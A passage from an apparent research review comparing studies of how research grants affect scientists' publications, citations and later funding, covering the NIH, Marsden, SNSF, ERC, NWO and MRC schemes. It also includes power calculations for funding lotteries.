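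Resubmission may also lower the estimate. Applicants who lose and then succeed with a revised proposal get the grant either way, so the cutoff estimate does not include them. It includes people who gave up after one rejection, and some of them may have done so because they already had other funding. Jacob and Lefgren therefore expect the effect on all applicants near the cutoff to be somewhat larger than the one they measured.

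If their explanation is right, a grant should add more in a country where researchers have fewer places to apply.

### Countries with fewer funders

New Zealand is one such country, and the Marsden Fund is its leading funder of basic research. *The Effect of Public Funding on Research Output* (Gush, Jaffe and colleagues, 2015) examined 1,263 proposals that had reached the fund's second round. The panels had already rejected 71 to 84% of applications from a one-page outline, and they funded 41% of the rest. A standard grant paid up to about NZ$300,000 a year for three years. The study counted every paper by every team member up to 2012, whether or not it came from the project.

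The study's cutoff estimate uses only the six proposals on either side of each funding line. It shows an increase in output of about 12%, with a standard error of 21 points, so the data are consistent with anything from a 25% fall to a 70% rise. The main results come from regressions on all the proposals. In these, funded teams published 6 to 15% more papers, or 22 to 26% more when each paper is weighted by its citations.

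The estimated gain in papers depends mostly on how the regression treats panel rank. Funded teams published 6% more than their earlier record predicted. The gain rose to 15% when Gush and colleagues added rank and a few other factors, because teams with better ranks went on to publish less than lower-ranked teams with the same record. The higher estimate therefore rests on the assumption that the winners would have fallen behind the losers without a grant, and it includes the closing of that gap in the grant's effect. A model designed for counts of papers gave a gain of only 3 to 6%, which was not significant, but the gain in citations was still 16 to 22%. The journal version, *The effect of public funding on research output* (Gush, Jaffe and colleagues, 2018), lowered the citation range to between 11 and 22%.

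The regressions that include rank also adjust for whether anyone on the team won a Marsden grant in a later round, because later grants would have contributed to the papers counted up to 2012. This adjustment may remove part of the first grant's effect.

They also followed the roughly 1,500 New Zealand researchers on these teams individually, because the average team member had submitted six proposals and won 1.2 grants between 2000 and 2012. Each grant was associated with 3 to 5% more papers and 5 to 8% more citations a year for five years. The gain disappeared when the evaluators counted all grants since 1996 instead of those from the previous five years, and in 2018 they called the individual results inconsistent. They suspect that the individual model understates the effect because it treats all team members as equally affected, even those who hardly worked on the project.

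The New Zealand results do not show that grants matter more where other funding is scarce. The team and individual estimates lie on either side of the 7% that Jacob and Lefgren reported for R01 grants, and the New Zealand cutoff estimate is too imprecise to settle the question.

Switzerland seems to support the explanation better. The Swiss National Science Foundation provides by far the largest share of universities' outside research money, so applicants it rejects should have few alternatives. Heyard and Hottenrott (2020), in *The Value of Research Funding for Knowledge Creation and Dissemination*, followed 8,793 applicants for its project grants. They wanted an estimate for all winners, not just those near the funding cutoff, so they did not use a cutoff design. Their regression adjusts for reviewers' scores, age, sex, field and type of institution, and gives each researcher a personal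 baseline. Lead applicants with a grant published 1.21 times as many articles as those without one (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.22). For an average researcher, that means 5.6 articles a year instead of 4.6.

One extra article a year is four to six times the R01 estimate. Heyard and Hottenrott attribute the difference partly to a cleaner comparison group. They could identify people who had no project grant, even as a co-applicant, whereas other studies may have counted co-applicants as unfunded.

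In their second method, Heyard and Hottenrott paired each funded researcher with an unfunded one in the same field and year who had similar scores and a similar estimated chance of winning. The average logarithm of articles was 0.188 higher among the funded. They read this as 1.2 extra articles, but a difference in logarithms corresponds to a ratio, so it means about 21% more articles. The error matters little for articles, since their regression also gives about one extra a year. It matters a great deal for preprints (papers posted online before peer review), where they report about one extra but their averages imply only about 0.06.

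A larger concern is that the unfunded partners may have been unusual. The funded researchers had an average estimated 82% chance of winning, and their partners had 81%. Few people with such good prospects go without a grant, and those who do may be ill, changing jobs or busy running a department. Heyard and Hottenrott acknowledge that they may not have fully accounted for such circumstances. They also had to reuse partners, and about a tenth of the unfunded researchers served more than 160 times.

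The citation results suggest the same problem. Funded researchers had about 70% more citations than their partners in the first year, but only about 45% more by the third. If the grants had caused this gap, it should have grown as the new papers attracted citations, so much of it probably existed before the grants. Heyard and Hottenrott are reassured that their two methods agree, but both methods use the same records and would miss the same hidden differences. The estimated Swiss gain is therefore more likely to be too high than too low.

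### Who gains most

The best applicants, whom a cutoff study leaves out, might gain more than those near the cutoff. Some evidence comes from the European Research Council (ERC), which awards large grants to individual scientists across the European Union and associated countries. Corinna Ghirelli and three co-authors followed its applicants' publications for up to nine years, according to the Institute of Labor Economics (IZA) article *Does winning an ERC grant improve scientific productivity in the long run?* (2023). They studied Starting Grants, for younger researchers, and Advanced Grants, for established ones.

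Among applicants near the funding line, they found no significant gain in productivity except for Starting Grant applicants in physics. Because they tested several fields, that one result could easily be due to chance. The nine-year follow-up was long enough for most projects to produce papers, so its length is unlikely to explain the lack of a clear effect.

Ghirelli's team then compared how output changed over time for winners and losers of every rank. Winners gained more in several fields, including chemistry, medicine, and earth and space sciences. When the team split the winners by rank, the gain was significant only among those at the top.

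The strongest applicants may make the best use of a grant, but the panels may also have given their highest ranks to people whose output was already about to rise. A comparison of changes over time would credit that rise to the grant. Careers do accelerate at different rates: in New Zealand, young researchers who applied to the Marsden Fund's early-career scheme beat their past record by about 16% more than other applicants, whether or not they won. IZA suggests that costly peer review may be worthwhile for the top group but unnecessary near the funding cutoff, where funders could try partial lotteries.

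The evidence on age is mixed. Jacob and Lefgren found larger gains from R01 grants among researchers under 45, and Heyard and Hottenrott found the largest gains in the youngest and oldest groups. Gush and colleagues found no sign that young researchers benefited more in proportion to their output, although the young researchers' grants were about a third the size of standard grants.

A British study of early-career researchers found no gain in papers from funding. Stavropoulou and Viney (2026), in *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes*, compared 814 applicants who had reached the last stage of a Medical Research Council competition, 408 of them successful. They had no cutoff, so they weighted the applicants to make the funded and unfunded groups similar in age, earlier funding, publications and other characteristics. The difference in papers per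 year was −0.001 on a standardised scale, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.139 to 0.136. Citations did not differ significantly either.

Stavropoulou and Viney left out 45 unsuccessful applicants who had won a similar award from another funder, which should make the grants look better than they were. Their finding of no gain is therefore more convincing as evidence about this funder's offer, but not about the value of having any award.

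Stavropoulou and Viney found that successful women received more citations than unsuccessful women, by 0.155 on the standardised scale, while successful men received slightly fewer than unsuccessful men. In interviews, women stressed the value of protected research time, maternity provision and mentoring, and Stavropoulou and Viney suggest that this support explains the result. However, the difference between the two effects is about 0.21 with a standard error of about 0.12, which is not quite statistically significant. The women's result needs to be confirmed at another funder before it is used to set policy.

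### Whether panels could tell who would publish more

Gush and colleagues included panel rank to correct for selection bias, but were surprised to find none. Among teams with the same earlier output, the lowest-ranked later produced 20 to 30% more than the highest-ranked. Without controlling for earlier output, they found no relationship between rank and later output. They suggest that panels gave too much weight to past publications. Panel scores and outside referees' scores predicted later output no better than rank did.

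This result covers only proposals that had already passed a highly selective first round. Gush and colleagues say the panels struggled partly for this reason, and also because research is inherently uncertain and the panels had to rank proposals from very different fields. They contrast the result with Li and Agha's study of more than 130,000 funded NIH projects, in which a score one standard deviation worse was associated with 7% fewer papers and 15% fewer citations. NIH review groups are more specialised, which may explain the difference.

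If rank really does not predict output, the Marsden panels chose among second-round proposals almost at random, and the simple comparison that gave 6% more papers contains little selection bias. The bias was substantial at the NIH, where adding controls cut the apparent gain from an R01 by more than half.

Gush and colleagues accept that the panels may have been looking for something other than publications, but find it hard to imagine a successful Marsden programme whose research was not highly cited. They think the second round may waste researchers' and reviewers' time. According to the Science Media Centre's *Marsden Fund under the microscope*, they suggested that the fund could spend less on it.

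### What paper and citation counts miss

In several of these studies, grants led to more papers but not to better-cited work. *The Impact of National Research Funds* (Benavente, Crespi and colleagues, 2012) compared applicants just above and just below the funding cutoff at FONDECYT, Chile's national research fund, counting publications up to 2002 and citations up to 2005. Those above the cutoff published significantly more, by about two papers according to Heyard and Hottenrott's summary, but their work was no better cited.

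An earlier evaluation of the same fund, also called *The Impact of National Research Funds* (2007), used a cutoff on proposals from 1988 to 1995 and found no significant gain in the number or quality of papers. The evaluators thought the fund might be choosing the wrong researchers and projects. The later study included two more years of applicants. A larger sample can make an uncertain gain significant without changing its size, so the two results may be compatible, but a policy based on the first would have relied on a finding that the later study did not reproduce.

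*How Proposal Novelty, Topical Diversity, and Theory-Practice Balance Shape Scholarly Outcomes* (2026) examines education grants from the US National Science Foundation. Funded researchers published more in all four of the foundation's education divisions, but average citations per paper fell by about 9 to 15, a statistically significant fall in three divisions. The study compares changes over time and uses neither scores nor a cutoff, so the effect could partly reflect how the foundation chose its grantees.

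A grant can lower a researcher's average citations per paper without reducing the influence of their work. Suppose a researcher would have published ten papers with 20 citations each, and a grant leads to one more paper with five citations. The average falls from 20 to 18.6, but total citations rise from 200 to 205. Total citations are therefore the better guide to what a grant added, although they measure attention and not the value of the findings.

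The usual statistical methods also reduce the weight of exceptional successes. Jacob and Lefgren capped publication and citation counts at the 99th percentile so that a few extreme cases, some of them due to mistaken name matches, would not swing their results. Gush and colleagues and Heyard and Hottenrott used logarithms in some of their estimates, which shrinks large values. These are sensible ways to get a stable average, but if much of the value of science comes from a few discoveries, as Azoulay and Li argue, a grant programme could produce one of them with little change in its estimated effect.

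Jacob and Lefgren note that journals have limited space, so an extra paper by one researcher may displace a paper by another, and a gain for grant winners need not mean more published science overall. Grants can also change what people work on without changing how much they publish. In the regressions, F32 fellows published in journals about 9% more typical of their institute's field than unsuccessful applicants did, although the estimate at the funding cutoff was smaller and not significant. A funder that wants to draw people into a neglected subject may care more about such a shift than about the number of papers.

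## Studies of careers and later funding among applicants with similar scores

A grant appears to add few papers for researchers near the funding line, but it may still help them win the next grant, become professors or stay in research. In 1968 the sociologist Robert Merton named the self-reinforcing advantage of early winners the Matthew effect, after the biblical line that those who have will be given more. Selection bias can produce the same pattern, so the best evidence comes from comparing applicants with nearly equal scores.

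### Dutch early-career grants

Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018), in *The Matthew effect in science funding*, studied the Veni grant, which gives recent PhDs €250,000. The Dutch funder, NWO, awards the grant strictly by score, so every winner has a higher score than every loser. Bol and colleagues compared applicants in the first two ranks above the funding line (near wins) with those in the first two ranks below it (near misses).

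| Later outcome | Near misses | Near wins |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Applied for NWO's mid-career grant, the Vidi | 40% | 59% |
| Won a Vidi | 10% | 26% |
| Was a full professor in 2018, 10 to 16 years later | 19% | 28% |

All three differences are statistically significant. Other neighbouring ranks did not differ significantly in how often people applied for a Vidi or won one, so the jump at the line probably comes from the grant and not from a steady rise in quality with rank.

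Bol and colleagues added up each person's winnings in four large competitions, two run by NWO and two by the European Research Council, excluding the Veni itself. Near wins had received an average of €40,000 more than near misses after four years and about €180,000 more after eight, by which time they had received more than twice as much. They won later grants more often than near misses did, but those grants were no larger. The totals leave out other funders, so they overstate the gap if near misses received more money elsewhere.

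Part of the gap arose because near misses applied less often. Among those who applied for a Vidi, 44% of near wins and 25% of near misses succeeded (the second row of the table divided by the first). If the near misses had applied as often as the near wins and kept their own success rate, about 15% of them would have won, and the 16-point gap would have shrunk by 5 points. If the near wins had applied as rarely as the near misses, about 18% of them would have won, and the gap would have shrunk by 8 points. The difference in application rates explains between a third and a half of the gap. Even a third may be too high, because the near misses who did not apply were probably less promising candidates than those who did.

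Bol and colleagues found that most of the missing applicants had chosen not to compete, rather than leaving academia or moving abroad. Telling unsuccessful applicants how close they came would cost a funder almost nothing and might keep some from concluding that they have no chance.

The rest of the gap comes from higher success among those who applied. Publications, citations and the h-index (a combined measure of the two) did not jump at the funding line, and they rose with rank in the same way after the competition as before it, so the first grant does not appear to have led to better work that impressed the next panel. Reviewers may instead treat a past award as a sign of quality, or the money may buy time to write a better proposal, and the data cannot separate these two remaining explanations.

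### American scientists who just missed a grant

*Early-career setback and future career impact* (Wang, Jones and Wang, 2019) followed junior scientists, defined as those who had first applied to the NIH within the previous three years, who sought R01 grants from the agency between 1990 and 2005. Of those who scored within five points of the funding line, 561 were near wins and 623 were near misses. The two groups did not differ significantly on any of 11 characteristics measured before the decision, including publications, citations and the reputation of their institutions. An R01 was worth an average of $1.3 million over five years.

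Missing the grant drove some applicants out of the NIH system. In the following year, the near-miss group had 11.2% fewer active members, where "active" means that they applied for or received an NIH grant at some later point. The gap was 11.8% in the seventh year and then narrowed. Using the correction for a fuzzy cutoff, Wang and colleagues estimated that one near miss led to a 12.6% chance of being absent from the NIH system for the next ten years.

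Wang and colleagues found that near misses who stayed active published about as many papers as near wins who stayed active, but a larger share of the near misses' papers were hits, meaning they were among the 5% most cited in their field and year.

| Among researchers who stayed active | Near misses | Near wins |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of papers that were hits, years 1 to 5 | 16.1% | 13.3% |
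| Citations per paper, years 1 to 5 | 32.3 | 27.0 |
| Citations per paper, years 6 to 10 | 32.3 | 28.8 |

The near misses did this with $0.29 million less per person in NIH funding than the near wins over the first five years, and a search of grant records worldwide found no sign that they had made up the difference elsewhere. Clinical trials made up 4.8% of their papers, compared with 3.2% of the near wins' papers. Wang and colleagues concluded that an early setback seems to improve the work of those who persevere.

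Wang and colleagues looked for a change in behaviour that could explain the improvement. Near misses might have turned to newer topics, found more eminent collaborators, changed direction or moved to another institution. The near misses showed only a slight tendency to move into fashionable topics, and adjusting for all of these possibilities did not remove the gap. Wang and colleagues suggest that the explanation is effort or grit, which the records do not measure. But if the weaker near misses had left, the rest would also look better, even if nobody had changed how they worked.

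### Why comparing only those who stay misleads

In a hypothetical lottery with 100 winners and 100 losers, each group has 50 stronger researchers and 50 weaker ones. Hits make up 20% of the stronger researchers' papers and 10% of the weaker researchers' papers. The grant does not improve anyone's papers.

1. All 100 winners stay in research, and 15% of their papers are hits.
2. Losing discourages 20 of the weaker losers, who leave.
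3. The 80 remaining losers are 50 stronger and 30 weaker researchers, so 16.25% of their papers are hits.
4. An evaluator who looks only at people still in research concludes that losing improved their work.

The grant did some good even though nobody's work improved. If everyone who stays in research publishes 20 papers, the winners produce 300 hit papers and the losers 260. The grant kept 20 people in research who together wrote 40 hit papers, but comparing only those who stayed makes this benefit look like harm.

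A lottery makes winners and losers alike on the day of the draw, but the result influences who stays in research afterwards, so comparing only those who stayed can still mislead. The same is true of a score cutoff. To avoid this error, an evaluator has to keep everyone who entered the draw and count zero papers for those who published nothing. This works for totals, such as hit papers per applicant, but not for averages, such as citations per paper, which are undefined for someone with no papers. An evaluator who reports only averages therefore excludes the people who left, even without intending to.

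Wang and colleagues called this problem the screening hypothesis. They found that the near misses and near wins who stayed had similar records before the decision, which suggests that any screening was mild. They also matched the two groups on earlier record, sex, ethnicity and institution, and used the funding line as an instrumental variable. Both sets of estimates agreed with the simple comparison. However, matching adjusts only for differences that existed before the decision, and the instrumental-variable estimates for citations and hits again covered only people who stayed active. Neither method can correct for a difference that arose later because different kinds of people left each group.

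Their most relevant check was a "conservative removal". They deleted near winners until the same share of people remained in both groups, choosing those with the fewest hits and the most papers because removing them would raise the group's hit rate most. In the example above, deleting 20 weaker winners raises the winners' hit rate to 16.25% and removes the false gap. In the NIH data, the near misses' papers still had 1.17 times the odds of being hits after the removal. Wang and colleagues inferred that screening could not fully explain the gap.

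That inference holds if everyone who stayed after losing would also have stayed after winning, but it can fail if some of them would have left. Suppose the grant has no effect on anyone's papers, and stronger researchers have a hit rate of 20% and weaker ones 10%. Of 100 winners, 60 apply for another grant, 30 stronger and 30 weaker, while the others have enough money or move on. Only 40 losers apply again, all of them stronger researchers whose work is going well. The hit rate is then 15% for the winners and 20% for the losers. Deleting 20 weaker winners raises the winners' rate to 17.5%, which still leaves a gap of 2.5 points.

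How plausible this is depends on the definition of staying. A winner with five years of money has little reason to apply again soon, so a definition based on reapplying within a few years makes the problem more likely. Wang and colleagues counted anyone who applied at any later point, and got the same result when they counted everyone who was still publishing. The problem is therefore less likely under their definition, but still possible.

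The finding looks less dramatic in a rough calculation that includes the applicants who left. Suppose 80% of near wins and 68% of near misses stayed active, and that those who stayed all published equally often while those who left published nothing. At the hit rates for the first five years, the near-miss group as a whole would then have produced about 3% more hits than the near-win group. On these assumptions, losing had little effect on the group's total output of highly cited work but concentrated it among fewer people. The grants, at $1.3 million each, would also have produced no detectable increase in hit papers in these data.

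### Repeating both studies at six funders

Traag and colleagues (2025) repeated the Dutch and NIH analyses on new data in *The Matthew effect and early-career setbacks in research funding*. Through the Research on Research Institute, they collected more than 100,000 applications to 14 programmes at six funders: two national research councils and a provincial health funder in Canada, the Austrian Science Fund, Luxembourg's national research fund and the Wellcome Trust in Britain.

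Among all applicants, 26% of those who won an early-career grant later won another from the same funder, compared with 15% of those who lost. Near the funding line, the figures were 20% for winners and 18% for losers, so most of the overall gap came from differences between the applicants. The model's estimated probability that the remaining gap favoured winners was about 91%. The Dutch gap was far larger, at 16 points.

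Like Bol and colleagues, the team found that winners were more likely to apply again. In a statistical model covering all the applicants, a winner of average quality had a 36% chance of reapplying within five years, compared with 29% for a similar loser. This result held under nearly every set of assumptions and at every funder except the Canadian provincial one. But later reviewers gave winners slightly lower scores than losers in the main estimate, and the direction of the difference changed with the assumptions. That conflicts with the Dutch figures, in which near wins who applied succeeded much more often than near misses. Dutch panels may have given more weight to past awards, or the near misses who applied there may have written weaker proposals.

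RoRI's *Largest study of its kind shows that the 'Matthew effect' in science* reports the effect at all funders and in all countries, but most funders, analysed individually, showed no significant difference in later funding between near wins and near misses. In Luxembourg, where the fund encourages grantees to apply again, 46% of near wins and 14% of near misses won later funding. At the main Canadian health funder, near misses did better than near wins (50% against 38%), possibly because that funder gives bridge grants to some highly ranked applicants who just miss out.

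To measure the effect of early setbacks, the team compared citation rates relative to each field's average, which is set at 1. Among applicants near the line who applied again five years later, those who had lost averaged 6.35 between applications and those who had won averaged 3.90, which resembles the NIH result. But when the team included every applicant near the line, whether or not they applied again, citation rates after the first decision were nearly the same. This second comparison is the fair one, and it shows no benefit from losing. Traag and colleagues conclude that the gap among repeat applicants is probably a selection effect, since losers seem more likely to apply again when their research has gone well in the meantime.

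Three outside reviewers, whose comments appear with the paper, strengthen the doubts. One notes that the setback effect appears to come only from the Austrian funder. Another asks why the team chose a five-year gap when the effect was absent over ten years, although the NIH effect lasted for ten. The same reviewer offers an explanation that doesn't involve selection: some early-career awards require a new line of research, which takes time to attract citations, so near wins would look worse for a few years and later catch up.

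Most of the funders in the replication had no fixed cutoff, so the team estimated where the line would have fallen and compared the five funded and the five unfunded applications closest to it, which brings back some selection bias. The team also saw only applications to the same funder, so it could not distinguish people who gave up after losing from those who turned to another funder. That would make the winners' advantage appear larger than it is. The model of all applicants, which infers each person's quality from review scores and citations, gave a positive effect of funding on later citations under some assumptions and a negative one under others.

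Neither study reanalysed the other's data, and the six funders do not include the NIH or NWO, so the original findings may still be correct for those two. But when both effects were tested on several funders, the evidence supported the Matthew effect and not the setback effect. Funders should not assume that rejecting young scientists does them good, as Wang and colleagues also say.

### British awards that raised income but not output

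The British study of early-career medical awards found a large effect on research income but no detectable effect on papers or citations. The Medical Research Council's records of scores were too incomplete for a cutoff study, so Stavropoulou and Viney used propensity-score weighting to estimate the effect on income, as they had for papers and citations. Part of the gain in income may therefore reflect promise that the board noticed but that isn't in the records.

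| Yearly research income after applying | Effect of the award | Effect in standard deviations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All grants the person took part in | 3.2 (95% interval 2.4 to 4.1) | 0.60 |
| Grants the person led | 6.6 (95% interval 5.9 to 7.3) | 1.23 |

Effects of more than one standard deviation are rare in social science, and this one appeared in both women and men. Its size in pounds is less clear. An earlier version, *Gender, Ethnicity and Funding of Early Career Researchers* (Stavropoulou and Viney, 2023), listed income as standardised pounds. A standardised variable has an average of zero, but unsuccessful applicants averaged 5.6 for grants they led, and the award raised this by 6.8. The numbers would fit logarithms of pounds. People with no income pull the average down sharply on that scale, so the estimate would mainly measure how many people led any grant at all.

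The published version does not state whether income after applying includes the award itself. If it does, much of the effect is the award, since every winner leads at least that grant. Bol and colleagues left the first grant out of their total for this reason. A separate analysis by Dolby, of the council's evaluation team, suggests that many winners do receive further funding. Depending on the scheme, 50 to 59% of researchers whose awards ended between 2011 and 2015 went on to spend more than £100,000 a year from new grants. But Dolby had no unsuccessful applicants to compare them with.

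The earlier version also reports that 412 of 424 winners (97%) were still in academia in 2021, compared with 976 of 1,646 unsuccessful applicants (59%). The difference cannot all be due to the award, because most of the unsuccessful applicants had failed at an early stage of the competition and the groups were not alike. The main analysis in that version excluded everyone who had left academia, on the grounds that such people do not apply for grants and rarely publish. This is the error described above, and it leaves out whether people stay in academia, one of the most important outcomes an award could affect.

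The 2026 version included people who had left, and its results for papers and income hardly changed. But the comparisons by sex include only 659 of the 814 applicants. If most of the missing applicants had no later papers, the women's gain in citations could partly reflect who stayed.

The council welcomed the study. In *Early career funding improves scientific influence and citations for women*, Wigmore quotes Viney as saying it gives "robust evidence" of lasting benefits. That description is fair for income if the award itself is excluded, but not for papers and citations in the whole sample, where the estimates were close to zero. The accepted manuscript discloses that Viney was the council's director of strategic evaluation at the time and that Stavropoulou was on secondment there.

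### What more income without more output implies

In both the Dutch and the British data, winners went on to receive more money but did not publish measurably more. This pattern has several possible explanations, which lead to different views of what the grant was worth.

| Why later income rises | What the grant is worth |
| --- | --- |
| Reviewers take a past award as a sign of quality | Valuable to the winner, but it only moves money between researchers |
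| Winners apply more often | Valuable if good researchers would otherwise have given up, though feedback or encouragement might do the same more cheaply |
| Winners have time and pilot results for a better proposal | Valuable if the better proposals lead to better research, and not only to better writing |
| The grant keeps people in research | Depends on what they would have done elsewhere and on who takes their place |

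*Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* also raises the possibility that some concentration of money is appropriate because some researchers are better than others. That is a good reason for panels to keep funding proven scientists, but it explains much less of the gap in later funding between applicants ranked just above and just below the funding cutoff, who were about equally good when the first panel judged them.

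The first row of the table matters most to anyone who judges a grant by follow-on funding, because a funder's budget is limited. Suppose 100 applicants draw lots for 50 early-career grants, then later compete for 18 mid-career grants. At the Dutch rates, 13 of the early winners and 5 of the losers would succeed. If the first grant had made no difference, each group would have won about nine, so the gap of eight comes entirely from four grants moving from the losers to the winners. A report that counted the 13 grants as money the scheme had "attracted" would be counting money that would have gone to researchers in the pool anyway. The pool's total funding would change only if the winners brought in money from outside the system, for example from foreign funders.

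The lack of extra papers also needs an explanation, since the winners had both the first grant and more money later. Near misses may have found other money, as Jacob and Lefgren suggested for the R01, and the Dutch total covers only four competitions. The later money may also have come too late for the resulting papers to appear. Or extra money may add little for researchers who already have a salary and some support, in which case the later grants would add as little as the first.

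Lotteries could help separate the effects of reputation and money, because only some funders tell winners that chance decided their award. If later reviewers favor past grant winners because they think a panel selected them, the advantage should shrink when everyone knows that the award came from a draw. If the money itself makes the difference, by giving winners time, pilot results or a longer stay in research, the advantage should be about the same either way.

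## Whether the findings conflict and how many grants would settle it

In the New Zealand lottery, winners published slightly less than losers, while most studies of applicants with similar scores estimate that a grant adds papers. The lottery was so small, though, that its result is compatible with nearly all the other results.

### The estimates side by side

The table restates the main results as percentage changes in the number of papers.

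| Grant | Method | Best estimate | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Explorer Grants, New Zealand | Lottery | −5% | −33% to +39% |
| Marsden Fund, New Zealand | Cutoff | +12% | −25% to +70% |
| R01, United States | Cutoff | +6% | −7% to +19% |
| Project grants, Switzerland | Regression | +21% | +19% to +22% |

The first row gives the rate ratio of 0.95, with an interval from 0.67 to 1.39, that Barnett and colleagues reported for 88 researchers. The interval contains gains of 7% and 15%, which are ratios of 1.07 and 1.15. It also contains the whole range of 6 to 15% that Gush and colleagues estimated for Marsden teams by regression. The lottery's interval for citations, 0.79 to 1.43, contains Gush and colleagues' gain of 11 to 22% in citation-weighted papers.

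If Explorer Grants really raised output by 10%, a trial of this size would still show a ratio of 0.95 or lower about one time in five, through the luck of the draw. The Swiss gain of 21% fits least well. Even so, it lies only about 1.3 standard errors from the lottery's estimate, and statisticians usually want about two before they call results different. (A standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and the truth that chance alone produces.)

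Stavropoulou and Viney found no gain in papers from British early-career medical awards, but their result does not contradict the positive estimates either. Their interval ran from −0.14 to 0.14 standard deviations, which is a range from a 14% fall to a 14% rise if the standard deviation of researchers' yearly output is about as large as its average.

The lottery results are evidence against very large effects, such as an Explorer Grant raising a typical winner's output by half within four years. But an R01 averaged US$1.7 million and an Explorer Grant is worth about US$100,000, so even perfectly precise studies of the two could correctly find different effects.

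### How many researchers a lottery needs

The published interval is enough to calculate what size of effect the New Zealand trial could have detected. The calculation uses logarithms because a ratio's interval is roughly symmetrical on a log scale.

1. The natural logarithms of 0.67 and 1.39 are −0.400 and 0.329, which are 0.729 apart.
2. A 95% interval spans 3.92 standard errors, so the standard error is 0.729 / 3.92 = 0.186.
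3. For an 80% chance of a statistically significant result, the true effect must be 2.8 standard errors from zero. This is 1.96 for the usual 5% significance threshold plus 0.84 for the 80%.
4. Since 2.8 × 0.186 = 0.52, and e raised to the power 0.52 is 1.68, the smallest rise that the trial could reliably detect is 68%.

Statisticians call the 80% the study's power and the 68% its minimum detectable effect. No study in the table estimated a gain even a third as large as that minimum.

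The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of researchers. To detect a 10% rise, whose logarithm is 0.0953, the standard error must fall to 0.0953 / 2.8 = 0.034. That is about 5.5 times smaller than in New Zealand, so the trial would need about 30 times as many researchers, or roughly 2,600. The same steps give the other figures below.

| True rise | Researchers needed, papers | Researchers needed, citations |
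| --- | --- | --- |
| 7% | 5,200 | 3,500 |
| 10% | 2,600 | 1,700 |
| 15% | 1,200 | 810 |
| 20% | 720 | 480 |

These numbers include both winners and losers. The calculation assumes 80% power, with the same variation in output between people and the same split between winners and losers as in New Zealand. It also treats the Bayesian interval as if it came from a conventional analysis.

The totals depend a good deal on these assumptions. Raising the power to 90% adds about a third. An even split between winners and losers in every round would reduce the totals by perhaps a quarter. The New Zealand rounds were lopsided, so the 67 proposals that faced a real draw gave about as much information as 51 would have in an even one. Whether losers find other funding matters more. If 40% of them won an equivalent grant elsewhere, a true effect of 10% would shrink to a gap of about 6%, and the number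 of researchers needed would rise from 2,600 to about 7,000.

If about half the pool wins, a pool of 2,600 researchers would include 1,300 grant winners. The New Zealand council awarded 56 Explorer Grants in seven rounds, or eight a year, so it would take about 160 years to award that many.

The British Academy could reach 2,600 lottery entrants much sooner. It reports that it made 244 awards from more than 1,200 applications in the 2025–26 round, and that around 60% of applicants have passed the quality threshold in each round since the lottery began. That means about 720 people per draw, so four rounds of that size would be enough.

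These grants are worth at most £10,000, so their effect is hard to detect. Suppose an Explorer Grant adds one paper to the 15 that a researcher would otherwise publish, a gain of about 7%, and a grant a seventh of the size adds a seventh as much, or about 1%. Detecting a 1% gain would take some 240,000 researchers. Small grants may do more per pound than large ones, especially for people with no other research funding, but counting all of a researcher's papers is a poor way to measure the effect of £10,000.

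Cutoff studies have more data, but their precision also limits the effects they can detect. The confidence interval for the R01 grant implies a standard error of about 0.064 on the log scale, so even with tens of thousands of applications, that study could reliably detect only gains of about 20% or more. A lottery among about 700 researchers would have been as precise if their output varied as much as the New Zealand researchers' did. The Marsden cutoff estimate was slightly less precise than the estimate from the 88-person lottery.

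### When a small trial does find an effect

If the true gain were 10%, a lottery the size of New Zealand's would have only an 8% chance of producing a significant result. Any significant result would also be wrong about the size of the gain, because with a standard error of 0.186, an estimate is significant only if it is a rise of at least 44% or a fall of at least 31%. About one in twelve significant results would be a fall.

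Statisticians call this exaggeration the winner's curse. *A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial* (2026) illustrates it with Gelman and Carlin's simulation of a study with 6% power. The statistically significant estimates averaged 9.7 times the true effect, and 24% had the wrong sign. According to the guide, the main danger is that researchers will use the inflated figure to plan a larger trial, recruit far too few people, and then not understand why the first result failed to replicate.

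A funder that took a 44% gain from a small lottery at face value would conclude that about 180 researchers were enough for a follow-up, when detecting a true gain of 10% would take 2,600. The 7 to 15% range from ordinary competitions is a safer basis for planning. The winner's curse also affects which results people hear about, because a surprising gain is easier to publish than an inconclusive result. The New Zealand team published its inconclusive result, and future lotteries will be much more useful in combination if other teams do too.

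### Counting breakthroughs

Average output may be the wrong target for schemes that hope for a few exceptional results. Suppose that 1% of proposals lead to a breakthrough without a grant and 2% with one, so the grant doubles the rate. The number of people needed in each group, n, is

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates and 7.85 is the square of 2.8. Here that gives 7.85 × (0.0099 + 0.0196) / 0.0001, or about 2,300 winners and 2,300 losers. The evaluators would expect 46 breakthroughs among the winners and 23 among the losers.

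| Rate without a grant | Rate with a grant | Winners needed (and as many losers) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 10% | 430 |
| 1% | 2% | 2,300 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 23,500 |

If 88 people are split evenly between two groups with breakthrough rates of 1% and 2%, there is about a one in four chance that neither group has a breakthrough. A trial that small cannot distinguish a scheme that doubles the breakthrough rate from one that does nothing.

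Based on the table, a trial seems feasible if it counts a more common kind of success, such as a paper among the most cited 5% in its field. But that outcome is a sign of influence and may not track the rare results that the scheme exists to produce. Counting breakthroughs requires someone to judge them, and Stafford and colleagues expect this to take trained coders, or an adjudication committee that works for years.

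### Why a few large successes upset an average

Comparing average citations does not avoid the problem, because a few very large successes can determine the average. Suppose 100 projects win grants and 100 lose, and the grants have no effect. Of the 200 projects, 198 receive 50 citations each and two receive 5,000 each. If the draw puts one of the two in each group, both groups average 99.5 citations. But about half of all possible draws put both in the same group, which then averages 149 citations while the other averages 50. The grants would then appear to have roughly tripled citations or cut them by two-thirds, depending on which group had both highly cited projects.

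Precision improves slowly as samples grow. If one project in every hundred receives 5,000 citations and the rest receive 50, detecting a 10% rise in the average would take about 38,000 people in each group. If the standard deviation were only as large as the average, about 1,600 would be enough.

Taking logarithms gives a steadier estimate, partly because it reduces the weight of the largest successes. If a grant turned one project in every hundred from 50 citations into 5,000, average citations would double, but the average of the natural logarithms would rise by only 0.046, which looks like a gain of under 5%. An evaluator who cares about breakthroughs could report both averages, along with a list of the largest successes in each group. In a small trial the list would not prove anything, but it would show how much of the result depends on one or two people.

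### The trial that would compare a lottery with a panel

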